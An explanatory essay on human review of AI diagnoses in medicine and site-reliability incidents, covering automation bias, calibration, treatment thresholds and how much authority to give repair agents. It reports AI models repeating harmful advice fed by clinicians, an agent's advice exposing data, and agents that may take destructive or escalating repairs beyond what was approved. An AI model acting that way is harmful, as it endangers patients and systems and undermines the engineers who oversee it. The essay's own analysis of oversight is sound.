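In these invented figures, people who answer before seeing the AI's answer are more accurate than those who see it first when the AI is weak, but less accurate when it is strong. In the bottom row, the AI alone also does better than either pair. A trial with an accurate AI can therefore find higher accuracy when people see its answer first, even if that order makes them worse at catching its mistakes.

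### Trials with ordinary AI advice

In an early trial, access to GPT-4 did little to improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 50 US physicians to work with or without GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

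Some of the same researchers then tested whether a more structured procedure would help. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 physicians up to six written cases in an hour, along with a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its diagnoses with theirs. Twenty-seven physicians could use the AI from the start. The other 43 first answered using resources such as Google and medical databases, then pasted their answers into the AI and revised or kept them.

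Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% using conventional resources alone. The AI alone averaged 87%. The 3.0-point difference between the two orders had a confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of AI second to 7.6 points in favour of AI first. The trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9% higher (confidence interval 1.1% to 16%). They also took 631 seconds per case instead of 688, but that difference could have been due to chance.

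*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025, preprint) takes its 75% baseline from the second group's own first answers. Part of that group's improvement may therefore come from looking at the case again, though other experiments suggest that a second look alone does little. The researchers also assigned the order by session, with up to five people in each, so the trial has fewer independent groups than physicians. They planted no errors in the AI's advice, so the trial can't show which order helps people reject a wrong diagnosis.

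A newer trial used a stronger model and harder cases. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) recruited 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists in France. According to NephJC's *REFINe-ing AI's Role in Nephrology Diagnosis* (2026), the researchers rewrote every sentence and number in published cases so that the model would not recognise them, then picked ten at random. Participants in the AI group gave up to three diagnoses before seeing GPT-5's suggestions, and could then revise their answers.

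| | Correct diagnosis among the top three |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 37.2% |
| AI group, before seeing the suggestions | 25.4% |
| AI group, after seeing the suggestions | 57.5% |
| GPT-5 alone | 77.1% |

The AI group's first answers were worse than those of doctors who had no AI. Random assignment should have made the two groups about equally able, so doctors in the AI group may have put less effort into an answer they knew they could soon change. If so, asking people to answer first doesn't guarantee a serious independent diagnosis, and the 20-point gain over the other group is a fairer estimate of the benefit than the 32-point rise within the AI group. Even the 20-point figure may be too high for ordinary practice, since the comparison group had no other resources to consult.

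### What happens when the AI is wrong

For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

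Physicians given error-free AI advice scored 84.9%, and those given some wrong advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the three cases with planted errors account for all of it, the difference on those cases was about 28 points. Training did not fully protect the physicians from wrong advice, and it is unclear whether it helped at all because the trial had no untrained group. The trial also had no group without AI, so the physicians given flawed advice may have done worse than they would have alone, or they may only have missed the benefit of good advice.

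An earlier experiment with mammograms has the same gap in its design but found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did considerably better with wrong suggestions but still rated only 45.5% of those mammograms correctly, compared with 82.3% when the suggestion was right.

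A person who gives the same wrong answer as an AI may not have followed it, since a misleading case can produce the same error in both. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) separated these explanations in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant generated possible diagnoses in every consultation but showed them to the doctor in only some.

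When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. More than two thirds of the matching errors might have happened anyway. The 17-point difference is the best estimate of over-reliance, but it was not statistically significant, and the true effect could be zero or much larger. Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations with a correct diagnosis in the top three from 62.3% to 74.6%. A researcher at the company that makes the assistant co-wrote the study.

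In the nephrology trial, Bentegeac and colleagues found that only 1 of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a doctor saw a wrong suggestion. This result is much more reassuring than the mammogram experiment's, and having doctors answer first may have helped. But judging from the trial's totals, the 69 appear to include cases where GPT-5 was right, so the rate among doctors who saw a wrong suggestion was probably higher than 1 in 69.

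### Nurses given right and wrong predictions

Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, studied a task closer to watching a computer system for alarms. Participants monitored patients remotely and judged who was likely to need urgent care, with different combinations of AI predictions and explanations. AONL's *Study offers insights on using AI in health care* reports that the participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. More accurate predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%, while inaccurate ones sharply reduced it.

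If wrong predictions do more harm than right ones do good, an AI has to be right more than half the time to help on average. For example, if a wrong prediction lowers people's accuracy three times as much as a right one raises it, the AI has to be right more than 75% of the time. Severe individual errors can raise that threshold further. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, an article in AI Frontiers, warns that average gains can hide rare but severe failures. It recommends that developers test people and AI together, both on cases where the AI is right and on cases where it is wrong.

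There is little evidence from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by doctors who had an AI-generated assessment with notes by doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely distinguish the two groups of notes, so the doctors do not seem to have adopted the AI's assessments wholesale. They may have resisted the AI's influence, ignored its assessments, or already agreed with them.

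### When the person's answer influences the AI

Showing the AI the person's answer can also influence the AI's own. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's diagnoses, but it received both in the same message. In a sample they checked, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them, and in 3% when it hadn't.

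When the AI went second in the trial, it often repeated what the physician already believed, so the trial didn't test how order affects two independent judgements. This repetition may be why that order did slightly worse. A fairer test would give the AI only the case, without the physician's opinion.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured how clinicians' input changed AI diagnoses on 61 difficult cases, using eight models in 21 configurations. Adding an expert's reasoning, including the correct diagnosis, made the models list that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often, though some of this gain came from copying. Adding a plausible list of diagnoses that left out the correct one made the models list it 5.4 points less often on average. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. Telling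 three of the models that the clinician was uncertain recovered the lost accuracy while keeping the benefit of expert input.

The models also repeated dangerous advice. The researchers included next steps that a doctor without the right diagnosis might plausibly recommend, and other clinicians rated how much harm each could do. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps that could lead to death. The average across all the models was 32.1%, which fell to 5.3% when the researchers counted only the steps that a model repeated in more than half of its 20 runs.

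An engineer who opens an investigation with "nginx-thrift has a memory leak, please confirm" gives the agent a conclusion along with the problem, whereas "the nginx-thrift pods keep restarting" gives it only the observation. The engineer should still pass on facts the agent can't find for itself, such as a change someone made by hand that morning.

### Claude in Anthropic's incidents

Researchers do not appear to have published a controlled trial of engineers checking an AI agent's diagnosis of a failing computer system. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes deliberately impairing an AI's advice to see whether people still follow it, which would be a suitable method for such a trial. For now, the evidence about engineers comes mostly from personal accounts.

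Alex Palcuie is an engineer at Anthropic whose job is to keep Claude running. In his talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, given in London in March 2026, he said that he now often asks Claude about an incident before opening his own monitoring dashboards. He considers Claude superhuman at gathering evidence because it can query many sources at once and read thousands of log lines without tiring.

On New Year's Eve, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 was returning server errors. Palcuie asked Claude to investigate, and it traced them to an image-processing bug. It then found that about 200 accounts were all sending exactly 22 images, and that someone had created roughly 4,000 similar accounts in the same period. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would otherwise have reported an ordinary bug and not called in the team that handles account abuse, so seeing the AI's answer first widened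 the search.

Claude did much worse with a fault that Palcuie had seen many times. When a language model writes a reply, its servers store intermediate results in a cache so they don't have to reprocess the earlier text for every new word. If they lose the cache, they have to redo that work, and requests and errors rise together on a graph. Claude repeatedly concluded that more people were using the service and that Anthropic needed more servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. He could add a note about this fault to its instructions, but he expected Claude to keep confusing correlation with causation in other situations.

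Palcuie recognises a lost cache from experience, but he says the capacity explanation immediately sways newcomers to his team. Less experienced people were also easier to mislead in the mammogram experiment. Palcuie's account is one engineer's impression, and newer models may wrongly blame capacity less often. An engineer could check the capacity explanation by finding out whether users' requests increased before the errors began, or whether the servers were repeating old work.

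Other teams at Anthropic also ask Claude first. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes a colleague's late-night message that about 44 tests had stopped running. The engineer asked Claude, which found that the tests had disappeared when someone switched on a feature that morning. The matching times are an excellent lead, but switching the feature off to see whether the tests return would provide better evidence of the cause.

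Checking such answers also takes time. In *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'*, a discussion edited by Salter (2026), the incident specialist Beth Adele Long says that judging an AI's "wall of text" during an outage takes much more effort than judging a colleague's short remark. Engineers know which colleagues are usually right, but an AI tends to sound equally sure of everything. People can also misjudge how much time AI saves them. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) cites a study by the research organisation METR in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster.

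### Ways to present an AI's answer

Most proposed remedies change what people see or when they see it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared three formats for AI answers in a randomised experiment. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. Some worked without AI, while the others saw a single answer from GPT-4, a ranked list of five diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

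| What the radiologists saw | AI's first choice correct | Radiologists' gain over working without AI | Followed the AI's first choice when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The list did surprisingly badly for a format meant to prevent premature closure. Perhaps a list with reasons looked thorough enough that radiologists trusted its first entry.

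However, GPT-4 was also more accurate when it gave step-by-step reasoning. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the advantage of that format disappeared. That comparison leaves out many of the cases where the format could have mattered. The figures for wrong answers also rest on only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format. So the experiment is a good reason not to assume that a list protects people from wrong answers, but it doesn't prove that lists make people more likely to accept them.

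Explanations seem to help most when they expose a mistake. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) found in an exploratory experiment outside medicine that people over-relied on the AI less when an explanation made its error easier to spot. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, warns that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer to an AI more when its answer is hard to check.

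For the nginx-thrift fault, a useful report would show the live pod's 16Mi limit beside the template's 256Mi before naming a cause. An engineer could then quickly see that a leak doesn't explain the difference. Showing evidence before the conclusion might also reduce anchoring, though none of these trials tested that order. If the agent lists several hypotheses, it could add the "against" column from structured reflection to give the engineer something to check besides the ranking.

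Another option is for the engineer to write down a likely cause, and one observation that would refute it, before opening the agent's report. This takes a minute or two. The nephrology trial suggests that people may treat such a guess as a formality, so asking for the observation as well seems worthwhile. A team could skip the guess for routine failures and require it when the proposed repair is risky or the reviewer is new.

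### When human review lowers accuracy

In the nephrology trial, doctors' judgement didn't improve the result, though the argument for protecting people's judgement assumes that it does. GPT-5 alone was right in 77.1% of cases, while doctors who had seen its suggestions were right in 57.5%. In 178 answers, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Doctors corrected only 85 of these and kept a wrong diagnosis in the other 93, despite having seen the right one.

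*Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a similar problem in a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on one measure of accuracy, but seeing its results did not improve their performance on average. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, calls this automation neglect, which means giving a machine's advice too little weight. He proposes letting AI read the cases where it is confident, leaving the rest to clinicians, and showing clinicians AI advice only when they are unsure.

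Automation neglect and automation bias can occur in the same group of people. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad may ignore good advice in one case and follow bad advice in the next. Telling people to trust the AI more, or less, would then reduce one mistake but increase the other, so they need a better way to check the advice.

The AI doesn't always have an advantage either. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, reviewed the trials and concluded that people with AI did not always outperform AI alone, but they called the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between the AI and either group of physicians using it. Written cases favour the AI because someone has already collected the relevant facts. A doctor may notice something about the patient that nobody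 wrote down, and an engineer may know about a change that the telemetry doesn't show.

Troubleshooting agents vary too much in accuracy for one rule to suit them all. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, accuracy ranged from below 50% to 90% depending on the harness and the model. Engineers who often overrule a 90% accurate agent without new evidence will probably make its diagnoses worse. With an agent below 50%, they would do better to form their own view first. I would let a reviewer reject a strong agent's diagnosis only by naming an observation that contradicts it or a test that it hasn't passed. A person may still need to approve the repair, but that is a separate decision from whose diagnosis to believe.

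### Losing the skill to check

A team that always lets the AI go first may gradually end up with fewer people who can tell when it is wrong. Palcuie asks what an engineer learns from approving a repair that Claude suggested and seeing it work. Experienced engineers recognise a lost cache because they have dealt with one before. If agents handle the easy incidents, newcomers get less practice before they face a hard one.

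Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, connects this to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *The Ironies of Automation*. Bainbridge argued that automation takes away operators' routine practice but leaves them responsible for unusual situations, so they need more training than before. Kalache predicts that average repair times will fall while complex incidents take longer to resolve. He offers no data for this, and works for a company that sells incident tools and has helped develop simulated incidents for training engineers.

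The concern is still reasonable, and Kalache's comparison with aviation suggests a remedy. Airline pilots regularly practise rare emergencies in simulators because they may never face one in flight. Engineers could practise on injected faults like those in SREGym, diagnosing some without an agent and others with an agent whose first answer is wrong.

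## How sure to be before acting on a diagnosis

Doctors and engineers often have to act on a diagnosis that may be wrong, and how sure they need to be depends on the action. Doctors may treat suspected malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly. They want to be almost certain before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* uses these two examples to introduce the threshold, a probability above which treatment is worthwhile.

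The American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a formula for the threshold in 1975. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) extended the formula to cover whether to order another test first.

### The treatment threshold

Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has it, compared with leaving the same patient untreated. H is the net harm of treating a patient who doesn't have it. On average, treatment does more good than harm when

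p × B > (1 − p) × H

which is the same as

p > H / (H + B)

Doctors should treat a disease at any probability above 10% if the benefit of treatment is nine times the harm, or above 50% if the two are equal.

The formula often gives lower thresholds than doctors accept. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give this as a reason clinicians rarely use it. For example, De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, found calculated thresholds of about 2% to 3%, while most physicians said they wouldn't treat below 20% to 50%. The physicians weren't necessarily miscalculating, because they seem to mind a death caused by needless treatment more than a death from untreated disease, and someone with those values should use a larger H.

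Doctors do adjust in the direction the formula predicts. De Rooij and colleagues describe a study that inferred thresholds from doctors' choices in written cases about patients with HIV. For hospital patients who might have tuberculosis, the threshold was 79.6% if they were stable and 3.4% if they were unstable. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 41 people, nearly all practising physicians, and also found that fewer chose treatment as its benefit shrank relative to its harm. But they had been given the rule in the survey, so the result doesn't show that doctors follow it unprompted.

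### One hypothesis and three possible repairs

An engineer can apply the formula to the nginx-thrift fault, in which a webhook cuts the memory limit of new pods. All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose an agent suspects a particular webhook and, judging from past incidents, gives this hypothesis a probability of 10%. It then finds that a brand-new pod has a limit of 16Mi although the template allows 256Mi. If that finding is 20 times likelier when the webhook is at fault than when it isn't, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 20 to 9:

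probability = 20 / (20 + 9) = 69%

If the webhook is at fault, dealing with it now saves 30 minutes of outage, so B is 30. H depends on which action the agent takes.

| Action | Cost if the webhook is not at fault | Probability needed | Average result at 69% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt the nginx-thrift pods from the webhook, and undo this if it doesn't help | 2 minutes | 6% | 20 minutes saved |
| Switch the webhook off for every pod in the cluster | 30 minutes | 50% | 11 minutes saved |
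| Delete the webhook and its code without keeping a copy | 600 minutes | 95% | 166 minutes lost |

At 69%, the agent is justified in exempting the pods but not in deleting the webhook, although both repairs depend on the same hypothesis and evidence. Switching the webhook off everywhere also passes its threshold, but exempting the pods brings the same benefit with less risk. A threshold only shows whether an action is better than doing nothing, so the agent can't use it to choose between two actions that both pass.

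The figures can be quite wrong without changing the main conclusion. If the finding were only 5 times as likely under the webhook hypothesis, the probability would be 36%, which is still high enough to justify the exemption but far too low to justify the deletion. If a team minds an outage caused by its own agent ten times as much as one caused by the original fault, it should count the 2 minutes as 20, which raises the threshold for the exemption to 40%.

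Saving a copy of the webhook would do more to justify deleting it than gathering more evidence would. If the team could restore it in five minutes, they would need to be only 14% sure of the diagnosis before deleting it, instead of 95%. But reversing a change doesn't always reverse its effects. Meta could close the access that its agent's advice had opened, but it couldn't undo two hours of data exposure.

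### When another test is worth the delay

A test is useful only if its result could change the decision. Suppose an abnormal result would put the probability of disease at 98% and a normal one would put it at 76%. If doctors would treat at anything above 50%, they should treat without the test. If they need 90%, whether they treat depends on the result.

Pauker and Kassirer therefore replaced the single threshold with two. Below the lower one, doctors should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one they should treat without testing. Between the two they should test and act on the result. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give formulas that include the cost of the test, written here as c:

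lower threshold = [(1 − specificity) × H + c] / [(1 − specificity) × H + sensitivity × B]

upper threshold = [specificity × H − c] / [specificity × H + (1 − sensitivity) × B]

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative.

Suppose the agent could spend five minutes searching the webhook's logs for a record of it altering the pod, and that the search has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% (these figures are also invented). For an agent considering deletion, the search is worthwhile at any probability between 61% and 98.6%. If the probability starts at 69%, finding a record would raise it to 98%, which is high enough to delete the webhook, and finding none would lower it to 19%.

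For an agent considering the exemption, the same search is never worthwhile, because it takes five minutes and would save less than two on average, even at the probability where it helps most. The agent should make the exemption and see what happens.

The formulas treat each test as independent evidence. Böttcher and Felder make the same assumption when they combine tests, but they note that real results may be correlated. An agent that reads the 16Mi limit through two different tools shouldn't multiply the odds by 20 twice.

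Thresholds also change during an incident. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* makes this point about patients, because withholding treatment does more harm as they get sicker. Similarly, if an outage spreads from one page of an online shop to its checkout, B grows and engineers should act on weaker evidence.

### Why recovery doesn't prove the diagnosis

Exempting the pods is a test as well as a repair, because their limit should return to 256Mi if the webhook was at fault. Doctors call this a therapeutic trial, or test of treatment. Glasziou, Rose and colleagues (2009), in *Diagnosis using “test of treatment”*, recommend it when one diagnosis is highly probable, the treatment works for most people who have the disease, and doctors can measure the response within a short time. For example, doctors may give steroids to see whether a patient's narrowed airways can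 reopen.

Patients can also get better for other reasons, such as the illness passing by itself or a placebo effect. They can fail to improve despite a correct diagnosis if the dose is too low or the treatment too short. Glasziou and colleagues cite five trials that used acid-suppressing drugs to test for reflux, in which stomach acid rises into the gullet. Compared with 24-hour acid monitoring, this test had an average sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 54%. If a doctor starts with a 50% probability of reflux, improvement raises it only to 63%, while lack of improvement is more informative and lowers it to 29%.

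A much more common therapeutic trial aims to rule a disease out. When a patient has a long-lasting cough and the first tuberculosis tests are negative, doctors in many countries prescribe an ordinary antibiotic that hardly affects tuberculosis. If the patient improves, they conclude that the cause is not tuberculosis. Divala, Fielding and colleagues (2020), in *Utility of broad-spectrum antibiotics for diagnosing pulmonary tuberculosis in adults*, estimated that doctors prescribe at least 26.5 million such courses a year. In the eight studies they pooled, 73% of patients without tuberculosis improved, compared with 33% of those with it. If those figures are right, improvement is moderately good evidence against tuberculosis, but all eight studies had methodological weaknesses and none was a randomised trial.

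Some of the same researchers then ran a trial, reported in *Trial-of-antibiotics to assist tuberculosis diagnosis* (Divala, Corbett and colleagues, 2023). They randomly assigned 1,583 adults who had been coughing for at least two weeks to azithromycin, amoxicillin or no immediate antibiotic. On day 8 they asked whether the patients felt better.

| Share who felt better on day 8 | No immediate antibiotic | Azithromycin | Amoxicillin |
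|---|---|---|---|
| Tests found no tuberculosis | 79% (310 of 392) | 89% (340 of 383) | 89% (346 of 387) |
| Tests confirmed tuberculosis | 74% (29 of 39) | 89% (25 of 28) | 77% (23 of 30) |

Most patients without tuberculosis would have improved without the antibiotics, so the drugs account for only about ten percentage points of the improvement rate. Patients with tuberculosis also tended to feel better. In the azithromycin group, improvement was equally common with and without the disease, so by the odds formula it was no evidence of whether a patient had tuberculosis. The groups with confirmed tuberculosis were small, so their true improvement rates could be quite different. Still, a doctor who relied on improvement would have wrongly ruled out tuberculosis in 48 of the 58 patients who had it and took a study antibiotic.

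Glasziou and colleagues suggest withdrawing the treatment and starting it again to see whether the symptoms change each time. One patient thought the drug theophylline was making their asthma worse, and six alternating periods of drug and placebo confirmed it. Sometimes doctors can compare treatment and no treatment at the same time. To test vitamin E for a disease that turns nails yellow, they treated some of a patient's fingernails and left the others as controls.

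The fingernail design suits computer systems well. An agent could exempt one new nginx-thrift pod from the webhook and create another without the exemption. If the exempt pod gets a 256Mi limit and the other gets 16Mi, a passing drop in traffic can't explain the difference. The agent could then remove the exemption, create a third pod and check that its limit falls to 16Mi again. It should use pods that serve no customers, because the last step deliberately brings the fault back.

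A restart is a much worse test because it can seem to help for a while whether the cause is a leak, heavy traffic or a low limit.

### Restoring service before finding the cause

Google's advice to restore service before looking for the cause fits the threshold model. Some actions work under several hypotheses, so engineers can add up the probabilities. Suppose a website fails soon after a new release, and an agent gives a memory leak in the new code 30%, a wrong setting 25% and an incompatible library 20%. All three would have arrived with the release, so a rollback to the previous version has a 75% chance of ending the outage, even though no single hypothesis has a probability above 50%.

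Similarly, doctors give oxygen to a patient with dangerously low blood oxygen before they know whether the cause is the heart or the lungs.

If the errors stop after a rollback, the release is a likely cause, but engineers still can't tell which of its changes was responsible, because the rollback reversed them all together. The rollback also restarted the program, which may have cleared a fault that will return. In the nginx-thrift case, a rollback would help only briefly, because the webhook would still be active.

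A rollback can also destroy evidence. Replacing a pod erases its memory and any logs and temporary files stored only inside it. If someone restores the nginx-thrift pods by switching off the webhook without recording it, an agent that investigates the next morning will find the template and live pods both set to 256Mi. Doctors face this problem with antibiotics, which can stop a laboratory from growing the bacteria in a blood sample, so they try to take the sample first if that doesn't delay treatment for long.

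Agents have an advantage here because they can copy a pod's settings, recent logs and events in seconds. Engineers can also take one failing pod out of service and keep it for study while they replace the others. A full copy of a program's memory may take several minutes. It does little to end the present outage but may be the only way to prevent the next one, so whether it is worth the wait depends on whether the team includes preventing future outages in B.

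### Whether stated confidence can be trusted

Every calculation so far has started from a probability that someone has to estimate. In a 2013 experiment, 118 US general internists diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder. They were right in 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. More confident doctors asked for fewer additional tests. If 6.4 means a 64% chance of being right, their average confidence in the harder cases would have passed a 50% threshold for acting, even though nearly all of those diagnoses were wrong. Four cases are too few to measure how overconfident doctors are in general, but they show that confidence can stay high when accuracy falls sharply.

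Recent AI models are better calibrated than this on exam questions. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions from 20 medical specialties and asked them to rate their certainty from 0 to 100. The researchers grouped the answers by stated confidence and measured the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. The weighted average of these gaps is the expected calibration error.

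| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 6.0 points |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 6.3 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 9.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 12.7 points |

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a model can be perfectly calibrated by always stating its average accuracy. If GPT-5 had answered "91% sure" to every question, its overall calibration error would have been close to zero, but nobody could have used those scores to tell its good answers from its bad ones.

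Averages can also hide larger errors on particular topics. In Boie and colleagues' test, the error ranged from 4.1 points for skin diseases to 14.1 for social and preventive medicine. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports on a model that was slightly too cautious overall. In most conditions it was right every time, with a typical confidence of 75% to 85%. But when some signs pointed to Alzheimer's disease and others to depression, it was right in only 4 of 9 trials and still 73% confident on average. Nine trials are very few, though the pattern resembles that of the internists. *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research* describes a masked version of a breast-tissue test in which models averaged 67.6 for confidence with about 50% accuracy, and were no less confident when wrong.

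Which model is better calibrated may depend on the measure. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* compares Claude and Gemini on blistering diseases of the mouth. Gemini had the lower expected calibration error (0.083 against 0.251), but Claude did better on the Brier score (0.047 against 0.056), which averages the squared gap between each stated probability and the outcome. The Brier score also depends on how well a model separates right answers from wrong ones, which someone deciding whether to act needs.

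*DDx-TRACE* (2026) is closer to a real investigation than exam questions, which supply the evidence and a short list of answers. Models start with a patient's history, request brain and spine scans one at a time, and after each step give four possible diagnoses with probabilities that add up to 100%. The score is the probability they place on correct or clinically acceptable diagnoses, minus the probability they place on the others. The best of the 13 models, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.531 at the end of its investigations, so it placed about 23% of its probability on diagnoses that didn't fit. Several models scored below zero, which means they placed more than half of their probability on such diagnoses. Gemini 3 Flash also judged which diagnoses were correct or acceptable, so its lead deserves some suspicion.

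For computer failures, there is little evidence beyond developers' experience. *ARGUS* (2026), a tool that diagnoses Kubernetes incidents, first let the model state its own confidence. Its developers found the figures uncalibrated and inconsistent between runs of the same scenario, so they replaced them with a label that ordinary code calculates from the share of tool calls that succeeded and how many other kinds of source contributed, such as similar past incidents. The label is more consistent, but it reflects how smoothly the investigation went rather than whether the diagnosis is correct. An agent whose queries all succeed can still misread the results, as Sonnet did in most of its failures in the study by Lu and colleagues.

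Poor calibration matters far more for actions that require high confidence. Suppose an agent is 96% confident but right only 86% of the time. Deleting the webhook would save about 5 minutes on average if the agent were right 96% of the time, but at 86% it loses 58. Exempting the pods is worthwhile if the diagnosis has even a 6% chance of being right, so it remains a good decision even if the agent is very overconfident. Until a team knows how often its agent is right at each level of confidence, it should rely on the agent's stated confidence only for actions with low thresholds.

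### How much authority to give an agent

Engineers disagree about whether agents should carry out repairs at all. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (Tane, 2026), the software developer Boris Tane argues that agents should respond to failures first and, if they get stuck, page a human with the evidence already assembled. Companies set their alarms to go off rarely because waking an engineer is disruptive. An agent can investigate a 3% slowdown that no human would get up for, and may catch a failure while it is still small. In the threshold model, agents reduce the effort of testing, which widens the range of probabilities at which testing is worthwhile.

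Tane also wants investigations to end in a proposed repair. The agent would fix some faults automatically and submit others as code changes, with the evidence attached, for an engineer to accept or reject. He is building a company on this idea, so he has a stake in its success, but he suggests starting cautiously, by giving an agent read-only access to the telemetry behind a team's noisiest alert and comparing its conclusions with the team's for two weeks.

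Beth Adele Long would keep agents read-only during incidents. In the discussion that Salter edited, she considers allowing trivial, low-risk repairs but decides against it, because any write access "powerful enough to be useful is also likely to be dangerous". She adds that incidents are confusing enough without having to undo a bizarre decision that an agent carried out at machine speed.

The exemption in the nginx-thrift example is a partial answer to Long, since it brings a large benefit and does little harm if the diagnosis is wrong. But this reasoning works only if the agent knows how much harm a mistake would do. An agent that has misunderstood the system may be wrong about that too. It might exempt the pods without realising that the webhook also gives them a security setting they need. Long's rule protects a team from this second error, but it prolongs the outage whenever the agent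 is right and has to wait for someone to wake up.

Hochstein expects some teams to follow Tane's advice and agents to fix many incidents. He regards operations work as control, like that of an autopilot, and cites Ashby's law, which holds that a controller needs more complexity to handle a wider range of situations. An agent's complexity therefore makes it capable of the job, but also makes its behaviour hard to predict. Tane's plan relies on the agent noticing that it is stuck. Hochstein worries about an agent that doesn't notice, tries a repair and makes the failure worse. Engineers who then join in have to work out what the system is doing and what the agent has done to it, perhaps while the agent keeps trying to fix it.

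This prediction isn't backed by data, but it points to a harm that the threshold formula omits if a team considers each repair separately. A failed repair is evidence against the diagnosis, but it changes the system, so earlier telemetry may no longer describe the system's current state. H is therefore larger for a second attempt than for the first. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, recommends alerting a human as soon as an agent's first fix fails. It also advises teams to start with repetitive jobs, such as clearing a full disk at 3 a.m., and to extend the agent's authority gradually.

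The dispute is easier to settle for one action at a time than for agents in general. A team could let an agent exempt a single program's pods from a webhook, require approval to switch the webhook off everywhere, and block the agent from deleting anything that has no backup. The harness should enforce these limits, because an agent that misjudges the danger of an action will also misjudge whether it needs permission. The harness should also save the evidence before each change and give engineers a single command to stop the agent.

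Even a read-only agent makes important decisions if it can page people. Anthropic has Claude check every relevant alert against written criteria and decide whether to page the engineer on call or let the alert wait until morning. A needless page disturbs someone's sleep, but missing a serious failure can lead to hours of outage. By Pauker and Kassirer's formula, an agent should therefore page an engineer even when it thinks the alert is probably harmless.

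## How to measure whether a checking procedure works

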